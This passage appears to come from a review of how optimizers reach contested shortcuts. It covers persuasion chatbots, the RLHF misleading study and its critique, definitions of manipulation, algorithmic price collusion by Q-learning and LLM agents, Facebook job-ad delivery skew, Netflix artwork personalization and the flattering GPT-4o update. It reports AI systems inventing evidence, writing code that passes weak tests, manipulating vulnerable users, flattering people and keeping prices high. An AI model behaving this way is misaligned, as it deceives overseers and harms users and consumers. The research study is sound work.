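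*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which chatbots pursuing hidden incentives changed people's beliefs, at least briefly, during everyday conversations about advice. Whether training for approval would lead a model to do this is a separate question, and answering it requires optimizing a model on data from people.

### Political persuasion and accuracy

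*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to a chatbot, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers told the chatbot to persuade, but in most conditions they did not ask for false claims, so accuracy is the result to watch.

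The researchers tried two ways of making Llama models more persuasive. In the first, the models imitated about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. The second used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

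| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

Optimizing the chatbots for belief change made them more persuasive but less accurate. Imitating successful persuaders improved their accuracy without making them more persuasive. The reward model increased the persuasiveness of commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 much less, by about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' draft replies were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

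The false claims may have caused the extra persuasion or been a side effect. The researchers found that the most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims, true or false, and that the reward model added about one claim per conversation. Telling a chatbot to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. But only 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. Models seem to make more false claims when asked for many facts because they run out of true ones.

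To separate the two explanations, the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. The share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but persuasion did not increase. Across all conditions, the number of false claims had no positive association with persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. In Price equation terms, inaccuracy seems to have spread because it accompanied a trait that raised the score. This evidence is only suggestive, because a 2.5-point change in false claims is too small for a sensitive test. If falsehood is a side effect, though, a company could penalize it without losing much persuasive power.

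That would differ from Wei and colleagues' mock trials, where false information was among the tactics most strongly correlated with the juror's belief. Their juror was a language model that could not check the evidence. Hackenburg's participants could have looked things up, and many already had opinions.

### Convincing people who are looking for errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied people who, unlike most voters and shoppers, were trying to catch a chatbot's mistakes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training a chatbot on a learned score. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In another, a model wrote a computer program, and evaluators had ten minutes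 to decide whether it worked. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

Evaluators approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after reinforcement learning, but the work was hardly more correct. They accepted 41% of wrong answers about the passages before the models were trained with a reward model designed for the task, and 65% afterwards. They accepted 30% of wrong programs before training and 48% afterwards.

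The evaluators' comments helped to explain why. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version invented more plausible evidence and no longer switched partway through from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators gave up on reading it and relied on a few simple tests, which its faulty programs often passed. In training, it had been rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. A detector that reads a model's internal activity did little better than guessing here, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

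Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that mistakes in the question-answering experiment produced much of the effect. They found that the code cut each passage off after a few hundred words. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the question-answering model had little chance of being right. The reward model was given no passage at all, so it had no way to check the answers.

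They then gave both models the full passages and replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened its passages again and hid them from the reward model, the model learned to do little better than guess, so access to the text mattered a great deal. They repeated only one of the three original experiments and did not recruit human evaluators. They accept that training on feedback can reward models for misleading people, and that this has happened in commercial products trained on users' feedback, the best-known being OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o.

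Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, that many companies have to shorten texts to save computing power, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to read it. The second point reasonably describes some human feedback. But unlike this reward model, people who have the passage and three minutes can check something. Wen's paper had also presented its method as standard practice without mentioning that it shortened texts or hid the passage.

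The evaluators accepted more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. It no longer supports the claim that ordinary training will usually have this effect. In a further run, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often. Both teams' results fit the explanation that optimization favours sounding right when the score can't distinguish it from being right. The programming result is more reliable than the others. The code also shortened about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that accounted for most of the effect.

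### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Few people would say they had been manipulated if a well-argued case for a new tax changed their minds. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions of manipulation and finds four recurring ideas: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It does not combine them into a single definition, because each has problems.

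A system has an incentive to influence someone if influencing them would increase its reward in training. One way to check for this incentive is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person's beliefs or behaviour. In the booking experiment, the chatbot's message makes the user believe that a ticket exists, and the user gives a high rating as a result. This incentive is not enough for manipulation, because training may never lead the system to act on it. The question-answering model that saw whole passages could still have earned reward by bluffing, but answering correctly seems to have earned more.

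Intent is harder to establish in a machine. To separate systematic influence from accident, Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. They stress that a system's intent does not excuse its designers. The therapy chatbot comes close to meeting this definition, since it changed its advice to suit the user's weaknesses. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it wrote in one case that it had to validate a methamphetamine user's beliefs to keep him coming back. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, and the researchers had repeatedly pressed the chatbot in the prompt to explain its motives.

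Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It explains why the false booking seems worse than open flattery, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* makes it central by defining manipulation as covert steering toward a hidden objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses the manipulative techniques that European law prohibits, accepts covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns against relying on it too much. People can be influenced by a technique they recognize, as when a shopper hurries even though she knows that "Only 2 left!" is there to make her hurry.

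Harm seems the most obvious of the four, but measuring it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. People's opinions and habits change without any chatbot, often for the better, so their starting point is a poor baseline. Researchers have tried to estimate how people would have changed without the system, which is difficult outside an experiment. Some influence bypasses deliberation and does good, as when a country registers people as organ donors unless they object. Encouraging a man to take methamphetamine harms him on any reasonable baseline. It is less clear whether a chatbot harms someone when it quotes a false statistic that leads her to a sensible view of housing policy. She may be no worse off for holding the view, but she judged it on inaccurate information.

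## Simulations and market data: pricing algorithms that reach high prices

Most of the optimizers described so far optimized a learned score, which can be wrong about what people want. A pricing program usually optimizes profit directly. When it earns more by charging more, engineers have no scoring error to fix, but customers have reason to object. Economists worry that several such programs, each working only for its own seller, will settle on supracompetitive prices, which are higher than independent competition would produce.

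This outcome belongs with the other contested shortcuts because nobody programs the high prices in and their legality is disputed. Competition law generally forbids sellers to agree on a price, but not simply to charge a high one, and lawyers have long argued about how to separate the two. That leaves it unclear how the law should treat a program that reaches high prices without an agreement.

### How Q-learning sets a price

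The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. It simulates a market in which two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. If each seller considers only its own profit for a single day, both charge about 1.47 (the low price). A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.93 (the high price). At these prices, the demand formula gives a seller the following daily profits (multiplied by 100 and rounded).

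| | Rival charges low | Rival charges high |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges low | 22 | 37 |
| Seller charges high | 12 | 34 |

On any one day, the low price earns more whatever the rival charges. Over many days, the more profitable price depends on how the rival reacts. Suppose a given profit counts for 95% as much as the same profit a day earlier. If both sellers charge the high price forever, each earns 34 a day, which is worth 34 / 0.05 = 680 in total. If one seller switches permanently to the low price, its total is 740 if the rival never responds, but 455 if the rival charges the low price from the next day on.

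Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, doesn't work any of this out in advance. The program keeps a table with one estimate of long-run profit for each combination of yesterday's two prices and its own price today. After each day it revises the estimate it has just tested:

new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (today's profit + δ · best estimate for tomorrow).

Here α is the learning rate, set at 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is the discount factor, 0.95. Suppose both sellers charged high prices yesterday, and the program's table lists a value of 600 for charging high again and 620 for cutting the price. The program cuts its price and earns 37 today. But the rival has been answering cuts with low prices, so the highest estimate in the table for tomorrow is only 460. The estimate for cutting falls to 0.85 · 620 + 0.15 · (37 + 0.95 · 460), or about 598. That is below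 600, so the next time both prices are high, the program will keep its price high.

The program also has to try prices that look bad, or it would never correct a wrong estimate. Calvano and colleagues made it choose prices at random every time at first, then less and less often.

### High prices and a forced price cut

The real experiment allowed 15 prices, which gives a table of 3,375 estimates. Calvano and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times, usually for hundreds of thousands of periods, until the programs' choices stopped changing. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, the sellers reached between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning rate and how much the programs experimented. In the main setting they reached 85%. The figure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

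These programs had no human examples to copy and no instruction except to earn profit, so it is clearer here than with any of the artists' names or sales pitches that the programs discovered the tactic themselves.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one trained program to undercut the other for a single period, then let both set prices freely again. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. Both prices climbed back over the next few periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, reducing the cutter's long-run profit by 3% to 4%. Calvano and colleagues read this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation. They also found that most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs couldn't remember past prices or gave little weight to future profits, as one would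 expect if the threat of punishment had kept prices high.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

Many economists use "collusion" only for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding those who keep to them and punishing those who don't. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Calvano and colleagues later called this "genuine" collusion, and used "spurious" for high prices that occur merely because the pricing programs have failed to learn that undercutting would be profitable.

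Buyers pay the same either way, but spurious high prices might not last in a real market, because a seller could profit by replacing a program that overlooks easy gains. The distinction also affects how closely the programs resemble a cartel.

There were good reasons to suspect that the high prices came from a failure to learn. Calvano and colleagues themselves discuss a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs without memory, which could not have punished anyone, restricted output even more than programs with memory. *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning sellers can lock in high prices when experimentation ends before they have learned the value of undercutting. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning with enough random exploration showed no collusion.

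The two categories may not cover every case. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) considers a seller that commits to a "no-regret" algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best fixed price would have. If a rival then optimizes against it, prices end up high, even though neither seller threatens the other and both price sensibly by ordinary standards.

### An audit with the learning switched off

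In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested the punishment interpretation on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers. They trained each pair in the same market, then froze their Q-tables to stop further learning. The original pattern reappeared, with the rival's price falling after a forced price cut in 1,013 pairs and both prices later returning to their earlier levels in 98% of pairs.

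The audit then forced one seller to *raise* its price, which should benefit its rival, but the rival's price still fell in 960 pairs. The audit acknowledges that this alone doesn't rule out punishment, since a strict rule could penalize any departure from the usual price.

Next they re-matched sellers from separate training runs. The original pairs had set prices 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but the new pairs reached only 13%. Calvano and colleagues had run a similar test in which the programs kept learning. Profits collapsed there too, but then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Whatever the programs had learned about keeping prices high worked only with the partner they had trained with.

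The audit also reports that in 914 pairs, all 225 combinations of yesterday's prices eventually led back to the same high-price pattern, so the pair would have recovered from any disturbance. This is weaker evidence against punishment than it sounds, because a punishment strategy that forgives would also return to the pattern from any combination of prices. Calvano and colleagues had interpreted much the same finding as a sign that their programs restarted cooperation.

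The most damaging test compared the profits from different ways of undercutting. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original study. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then computed the best possible plan against each frozen partner, which might involve several cuts in a row. This plan raised long-run profit by 17.5% on average. Retaliation therefore discouraged one-period cuts but not more profitable forms of undercutting, and prices stayed high because neither program had found those.

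The size of that opening is uncertain. Calvano and colleagues found that both programs played a best response in about half of their sessions, whereas the audit found this in one of 1,024 pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check looked only one step ahead. They had also stopped training at a fixed time. When they used the original stopping rule, the average gain shrank to 10.4%, though they tested only five pairs. A live rival would also keep learning while someone exploited it. Still, much of the case for genuine collusion rested on the forced price cut, which can't establish collusion by itself.

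### How long it takes

If a seller changes its price once an hour, a million periods last more than a century. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced the table of estimates with neural networks, so each observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices. Prices rose above the competitive level within 50,000 periods, or just under six years at one price change an hour. The sellers gained less, about 30% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit.

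Frick also found some support for punishment. In 36% of tests, a one-period price cut was unprofitable, and most of those cuts were still unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five periods. However, the share had been 41% early in training, when prices were close to competitive and there was little to gain by cutting, so it doesn't measure punishment alone. Frick also didn't compute the best longer plan, which is where the audit found its gains. The fastest way to high prices in these simulations involved no punishment. Sellers trained with another common method passed 80% in about 5,000 periods, roughly seven months, by charging high prices whatever the rival did.

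### Sellers that ignore each other

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* points out that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. Many firms use a simpler method: they fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, then charge the price that would be most profitable under that curve. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, show how this can raise prices above the competitive level when the curve leaves out rivals' prices.

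The cause is omitted-variable bias, the same statistical error that can turn a driver's postcode into a stand-in for group membership. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each one's sales are

100 − 20 · own price + 10 · rival's price.

Two sellers competing independently would charge 3.33. But suppose their prices have always risen and fallen together. When one seller raises its price by 1, it loses 20 sales but gains 10 from the rival's matching increase, so it observes a loss of only 10. It therefore estimates its sales as 100 − 10 · own price, and the most profitable price on that curve is 5, the same price a cartel would charge.

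In Baek and colleagues' model, sellers begin by trying random prices independently, so the model doesn't assume that prices move together at the start. If the sellers happen to try similar prices, all above or all below the competitive level, they then adjust in the same direction, which creates and sustains the correlation. With two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible starting conditions guarantee this. The effect also appeared in simulations of apartment rents in Greater Boston. Those simulations treat the rents people actually paid as the competitive benchmark, so they can't show whether real Boston rents were too high.

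The result depends on the sellers not experimenting much after the start. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, analysed sellers that keep adding random changes to their prices. With enough experimentation, prices converge to the competitive level even if the sellers ignore each other. With less, the same settings can produce nearly competitive prices in one run and nearly collusive ones in another. A seller that starts to track its rivals earns more than those that don't, and once all sellers do so, prices become competitive. Sellers that ignore their rivals can therefore reach high prices without threats, but each has a reason to start tracking the others.

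### Language models as sellers

Sellers can now hand pricing to a general-purpose language model. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market and told them in plain language to maximize long-run profit. Lee (2026) reports in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. Seemingly harmless details in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went, and the agents' written plans showed concern about avoiding price wars.

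Lee tested what happens when sellers use different models. Lee enlarged the market to four sellers and ran them on small, cheap models from four companies, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination. Lee prompted the models to seek the highest cumulative profit "over the long run" and did not mention coordination or undercutting. In this market, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

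| Models running the four sellers | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

GPT's figure is negative because its sellers' prices had drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying. An authority that looked only at profits would have missed the high prices, because the negative figure looks like a result of fierce competition.

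Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The market with one seller per model was clearly more competitive than the average single-model market, but the differences for the other mixtures are statistically weak. Gemini seems to have pulled prices up by opening at 3.00 every time and settling high. In markets shared with DeepSeek, however, the Gemini sellers earned less because they charged 1.85 on average, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79.

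Sellers rarely retaliated once prices had settled. After period 30, a Claude or Gemini seller lowered its price only about one time in five when a rival had just undercut it. Prices stayed high despite the limited retaliation, as they did among the audited Q-learners.

The models in Lee's study, though, are at least as likely to have picked up the tactic from their original training data as to have discovered it. Lee did not train them on profit. Each model received a table of the last 20 periods and output a price, and its original training data presumably included a great deal about price wars and cartels. For every model except GPT, words such as "collude" and "collusion" appear in the notes for between a fifth and a third of the periods, although a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. The instruction to maximize profit may have led the models to use an idea from their training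 data, much as "maximize conversion rate" led to deceptive features in website designs.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and Germany publishes the stations' prices, which made it possible to study real sellers. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no list of the stations that bought the software, so they used the stations' behaviour to infer which ones had adopted it.

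*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, explains how the team identified stations that had adopted pricing algorithms. The team looked for sudden changes in how often each station changed its price per day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly around the summer of 2017, when the software companies were promoting their products.

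Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of adoption using the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, as a proxy for a push from headquarters. Margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, rose by about 15%. If a station had been making 10 cents a litre, drivers would have paid 1.5 cents a litre more.

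The increase appeared only where a station had local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in areas where none did. An earlier working paper by Assad and her co-authors gave smaller estimates but the same pattern, with margins in two-station areas unchanged when one station adopted and 28% higher when both did. If the software had only helped each station predict demand, margins should also have risen when just one station adopted, and at stations with no rivals nearby. This suggests that the software weakened competition.

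The method has two weaknesses. A station's habits might change for reasons other than new software, and a headquarters that promotes software may change other policies at the same time. But neither easily explains why margins would rise only where every local station had changed.

The data give less evidence of how this happened. Where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, they became quicker to match a competitor's price cut but no more likely to follow a price rise. Clark and Ershov compare this to punishment, but also to price matching, which a seller might adopt simply to keep its customers. They don't know which stations used the same software supplier. A shared supplier's software might have coordinated prices by pooling its clients' data. The speed of the change is also hard to reconcile with the simulations. Frick notes that the stations' margins rose over a couple of years,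 far sooner than Q-learning would allow at one price an hour.

### Harm, mechanism and intent

Researchers can calculate the competitive price exactly only in a simulation, so the overcharge in these artificial markets is not in doubt. The comparison between German petrol stations lacks that exact benchmark, but it is much better evidence that real customers have paid more.

Simulations are better than market data for studying how pricing algorithms reach high prices, because researchers can freeze a seller, give it a new rival or make it do something it would never choose. Even in simulations, the explanation changed when researchers checked more than one kind of price cut, and it differs between Q-learning, fitted demand curves and language models. Petrol price data cover only the situations that actually arose, and could look the same under several of these explanations.

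Simulations also show that pricing programs can reach high prices without any human intending to collude. Calvano and colleagues wrote the programs themselves and gave them only the goal of profit. A real seller whose software does this could still be at fault, because a manager who knows this research could choose a program that tends to keep prices up. Wu and Zeevi observe that the opacity of such software makes this easy to deny. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software company in their data, but prices alone cannot show what the managers who bought the software expected it to do.

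## Deployed systems: job advertisements, personalized artwork and a chatbot update

Researchers who studied German petrol stations had to infer which ones used pricing software. Facebook's advertising system is easier to test from outside, because anyone can buy an advertisement and see what sort of people the platform shows it to. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on such tests, advertising a range of jobs to the same target audience. Facebook showed the lumber jobs to a group that was 90% male and the supermarket cashier jobs to one that was 85% female.

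### How Facebook chooses who sees an advertisement

An advertiser tells Facebook whom it wants to reach, how much it will spend and what result it wants, such as clicks. Facebook then decides which people in that audience see the advertisement. Whenever there is space to show a user an advertisement, Facebook holds an auction among the advertisers targeting that user. The highest bid doesn't necessarily win, because Facebook combines each bid with predictions of how well the advertisement will do with people in general and how much it will interest that particular user.

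Suppose, to simplify, that Facebook multiplies each bid per click by the predicted chance of a click. A sawmill bids $1, and the platform predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women will click on its job advertisement. The sawmill's offer is worth 3 cents for each man who sees it and 1 cent for each woman. If the best rival offer is 2 cents for either, the sawmill wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. No women will see the advertisement, although they would have supplied a quarter of the clicks if everyone had seen it. Real predictions and rival bids vary from person to person, so real audiences seldom divide completely by gender.

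Competition from other advertisers can skew who sees an advertisement even when the platform doesn't predict who will find it appealing. Ali and colleagues ran the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the audience at very low budgets and less than 45% at high budgets. This is probably because other advertisers compete harder for women, so a small budget reaches mostly men. An employer who spends little could therefore reach fewer women without knowing it.

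### Ruling out the advertiser and the users

To isolate the effect of an advertisement's content, the researchers gave all the advertisements in a test the same target audience, budget and running time. The advertisements also faced the same rival bids and the same mix of people online, so none of these factors can explain a difference in who saw them. If Facebook had ignored the content, all of them would have reached similar audiences, though not necessarily ones with equal numbers of men and women.

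The researchers first tested advertisements for bodybuilding and cosmetics. When the advertisements had only a web link and a blank picture, the audience was 48% male for bodybuilding and 40% male for cosmetics. Adding headlines and text made little difference. Once pictures were added, the bodybuilding audience was more than 75% male and the cosmetics audience more than 90% female.

The skew was there from the start of each run, so the platform probably wasn't responding to early clicks, as it might have if the first few men to see the bodybuilding advertisement had clicked on it and the first few women hadn't. In one test, the researchers let both advertisements run for six and a half hours and then swapped their pictures. The proportions of men and women shown each advertisement reversed within an hour, although neither sex had significantly changed how often it clicked.

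In one test, the researchers used five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, all made 98% transparent. A person saw a white square, but the file still contained the picture. When the ads targeted every adult Facebook user in the United States, the audience was about 60% male for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% male for the invisible "female" ones. The visible versions got almost the same results. Viewers can't have reacted to differences they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have analysed the files and predicted who would be interested.

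In this test, the researchers asked Facebook only to reach people, because the platform made the pictures visible again when they asked for clicks. The skew therefore occurs even when an advertiser doesn't ask for clicks.

### The job and housing advertisements

Ali and colleagues advertised 11 kinds of job for 24 hours, linking each to real listings. They ran five versions of each advertisement, each picturing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no one. Averaged over those versions, the audience for lumber jobs was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black, and the audience for janitors' jobs was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black.

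The figures for gender are more reliable than those for race. Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw an advertisement but gives no breakdown by race, so the researchers inferred race from location, which Facebook does report. They used public North Carolina voter records, which list each voter's race, to build a target audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others.

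For the job advertisements, however, the researchers used only one such arrangement, with the white voters around Raleigh and Wilmington and the Black voters around cities such as Charlotte and Greensboro. If taxi jobs appealed more to Charlotte residents of any race, the result would look like a racial skew. The researchers recognized this problem for the housing advertisements and ran each one twice, swapping the races between the two areas.

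The audiences for the housing advertisements ranged from 51% Black to more than 72% Black. An advertisement unrelated to housing also reached an audience that was about 72% Black, so the 51% is the more unusual figure. It came from advertisements for cheap houses to buy, which Facebook showed to relatively more white people than it did advertisements for luxury rentals. The researchers couldn't say which features of the advertisements led to this.

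These results describe the researchers' own advertisements, and other employers' advertisements might reach a different audience. The results also don't show whether Facebook's predictions were right. If women really would have clicked less on the lumber jobs, that would explain the skew, but the objection to it would remain, because a woman who wanted such a job would have had less chance of hearing about it. She also had no easy way to find out what she was missing. A newspaper reader can buy another newspaper to check its job advertisements, but a Facebook user can't look at the advertisements chosen for other people.

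The audit appeared just after Facebook had agreed in a settlement to stop advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode. The change stops employers from deliberately excluding women but doesn't address how the platform delivers advertisements. It may even give the delivery system more influence over who sees them, because advertisers who can't narrow their audience leave more of the choice to the platform. In the test with invisible pictures, the gap between the two kinds of picture was much wider when the advertisements targeted all American users than when they targeted a smaller random sample.

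### Later audits and official findings

The lumber result may only show the platform matching people to work they could do, since fewer women have experience of logging. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested this explanation in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by comparing jobs that need the same qualifications. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and Instacart's are mostly women. Facebook showed the Instacart job to a larger share of women. Qualifications can't explain that difference, and the natural explanation is that the system had learned the existing make-up of each workforce. The same test on LinkedIn found no such skew, so a platform can deliver job advertisements without it.

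The campaign group Global Witness later ran test advertisements in six countries, and its complaints have led to two official findings in Europe. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook's algorithm reinforced stereotypes by mainly showing "typically female professions" to women, and that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted it, according to Dotto's report for CNN, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The institute classed this as indirect discrimination, which covers neutral-looking practices that put one group at a disadvantage, according to MediaLaws' legal commentary, *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

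France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Meta's system treats users differently because of their gender, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The watchdog recommended that Meta make its job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report what it had done. A Meta spokesperson said the company disagreed and was assessing its options, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. In the United States, Meta had already agreed in a 2022 settlement to change how it delivers housing advertisements.

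Probably no one at Meta wanted women to see fewer advertisements for mechanics, and neither European body had to decide whether anyone did. The skew is best described as something the system discovered. Facebook set it to find people likely to respond, and it found that gender, or something correlated with it, helped. But the records it learned from may carry older skews. A woman who never saw a lumber advertisement couldn't click on one, and in the records her missing click looks much like a lack of interest.

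Outsiders can't see those records. They also can't tell whether the system uses gender itself or a proxy such as the pages a person follows, or how accurate its predictions are. Nor can they tell whom an advertisement would have reached with the predictions turned off, though Meta could test this in an afternoon.

### Netflix's artwork

Unlike Facebook's optimizer, which chooses who sees a given picture, Netflix's chooses which picture each person sees. In October 2018 the writer and podcaster Stacia L. Brown noticed that Netflix was advertising the film *Like Father* to her with an image of two Black actors, Leonard Ouzts and Blaire Brooks, although the film's stars, Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer, are white. Brown estimated that the two actors in her image had perhaps ten minutes of screen time between them. She asked other Black subscribers whether Netflix was doing the same to them "to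 try to compel you to watch".

Brown gave further examples, including an image for *Love Actually* that featured Chiwetel Ejiofor (TheWrap, *Netflix denies serving up posters based on users' race*, 2018). Several people replied with their own screenshots (Rao, *Is Netflix Misleading You Based on Your Race?*, 2018). In a Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral, Brown said some Black subscribers had told her that the images "tricked" them into watching something.

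Netflix denied reports that it used demographics to choose artwork. It said that it doesn't ask members for their race, gender or ethnicity and so cannot use them, and that the only information it uses is what a member has watched.

That can be entirely true even if Brown is right about the pattern. Two weeks after the complaints, a Netflix engineer explained the method at a software conference. *Artwork Personalization at Netflix* (Basilico, 2018) describes a contextual bandit, an optimizer that repeatedly picks one of several options for a person, records the result and adjusts its later picks. In a simple version, Netflix trains one model for each image to predict whether a given member will respond well, and shows the image with the highest prediction. Occasionally it shows a different image to test whether it would do better.

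Suppose an image of the film's two stars persuades 10% of members to watch. An image of the supporting actors persuades 14% of members who have watched many films with Black leads, but only 7% of everyone else. If these viewers make up a fifth of the membership, the second image persuades 8.4% of members overall, so an optimizer that had to choose one image for everybody would choose the stars. An optimizer that uses viewing histories would show the supporting actors to these viewers and the stars to everyone else. If most of these viewers are Black, the result is what Brown described, even though no one has recorded any member's race.

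Viewing history would then be a proxy variable, though perhaps only for taste. A white member with the same history would get the same image. As with Prince and Schwarcz's imaginary life insurer, the optimizer is using history as a proxy for race only if history is useful at least partly because it reveals race. Brown's complaint doesn't depend on whether this is so, because she objected to being shown an image that suggested a different film.

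Netflix had considered that danger. One of Basilico's slides is headed "Adding meaning and avoiding clickbait", and in his talk he counts abandoning a title, or not enjoying it, as a bad outcome. A reward that accounts for these outcomes should discourage the most misleading images, but a viewer who feels tricked and still watches to the end would presumably count as a success. The incentive to mislead is greatest with unfamiliar titles, for which Basilico reports that personalization helped most. In an interview, QCon SF's *Artwork Personalization @Netflix*, he said that a new title may get only one chance to appeal to someone.

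### What remains unproved about the images

Nobody has shown that Black subscribers saw such images more often than white subscribers did. The evidence from 2018 consists of screenshots that people chose to post after noticing the images. Any of these screenshots could show an image that the optimizer was only testing. Dark Horizons, a film news site, quoted a user who felt targeted despite rarely watching "black" titles. This could mean that the optimizer was using subtler clues in the viewing history, or that the image had nothing to do with the user.

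Gershon (2026), in *Under the Cover of Blackness*, took a more systematic approach and created Netflix profiles with different viewing histories. The profiles got distinct patterns of artwork, which differed in whether they showed Black characters and in how they presented them, including colours and facial expressions. Some images reproduced stereotypes and others undercut them. This supports the idea that viewing history alone can change how the home page presents race to a member. It was an exploratory pilot study with invented viewers, so it couldn't measure how often real Black members got images of minor characters.

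The tactic, if it was one, probably came partly from people and partly from the optimizer. Netflix's staff supplied the images, so a person must have decided that two supporting actors would make an acceptable advertisement for *Like Father*. Netflix also intended to match images to people's favourite actors, since Basilico's slides give "preferences in cast members" as one of the ideas behind the system. But no one seems to have asked for the combination, in which Black viewers get the Black actors however small their parts. The optimizer probably discovered that. To confirm it, Netflix would have to compare the images it showed with those a random choice would have produced. It already has the data, because it records the images it shows and the probability of each choice.

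### OpenAI's flattering update

Unlike Netflix, which never conceded that anything had gone wrong, OpenAI admitted a problem within days of updating GPT-4o, the model that most people were then using in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users had started to bring ChatGPT deeply personal problems, so OpenAI worried that the update could harm their mental health as well as annoy them.

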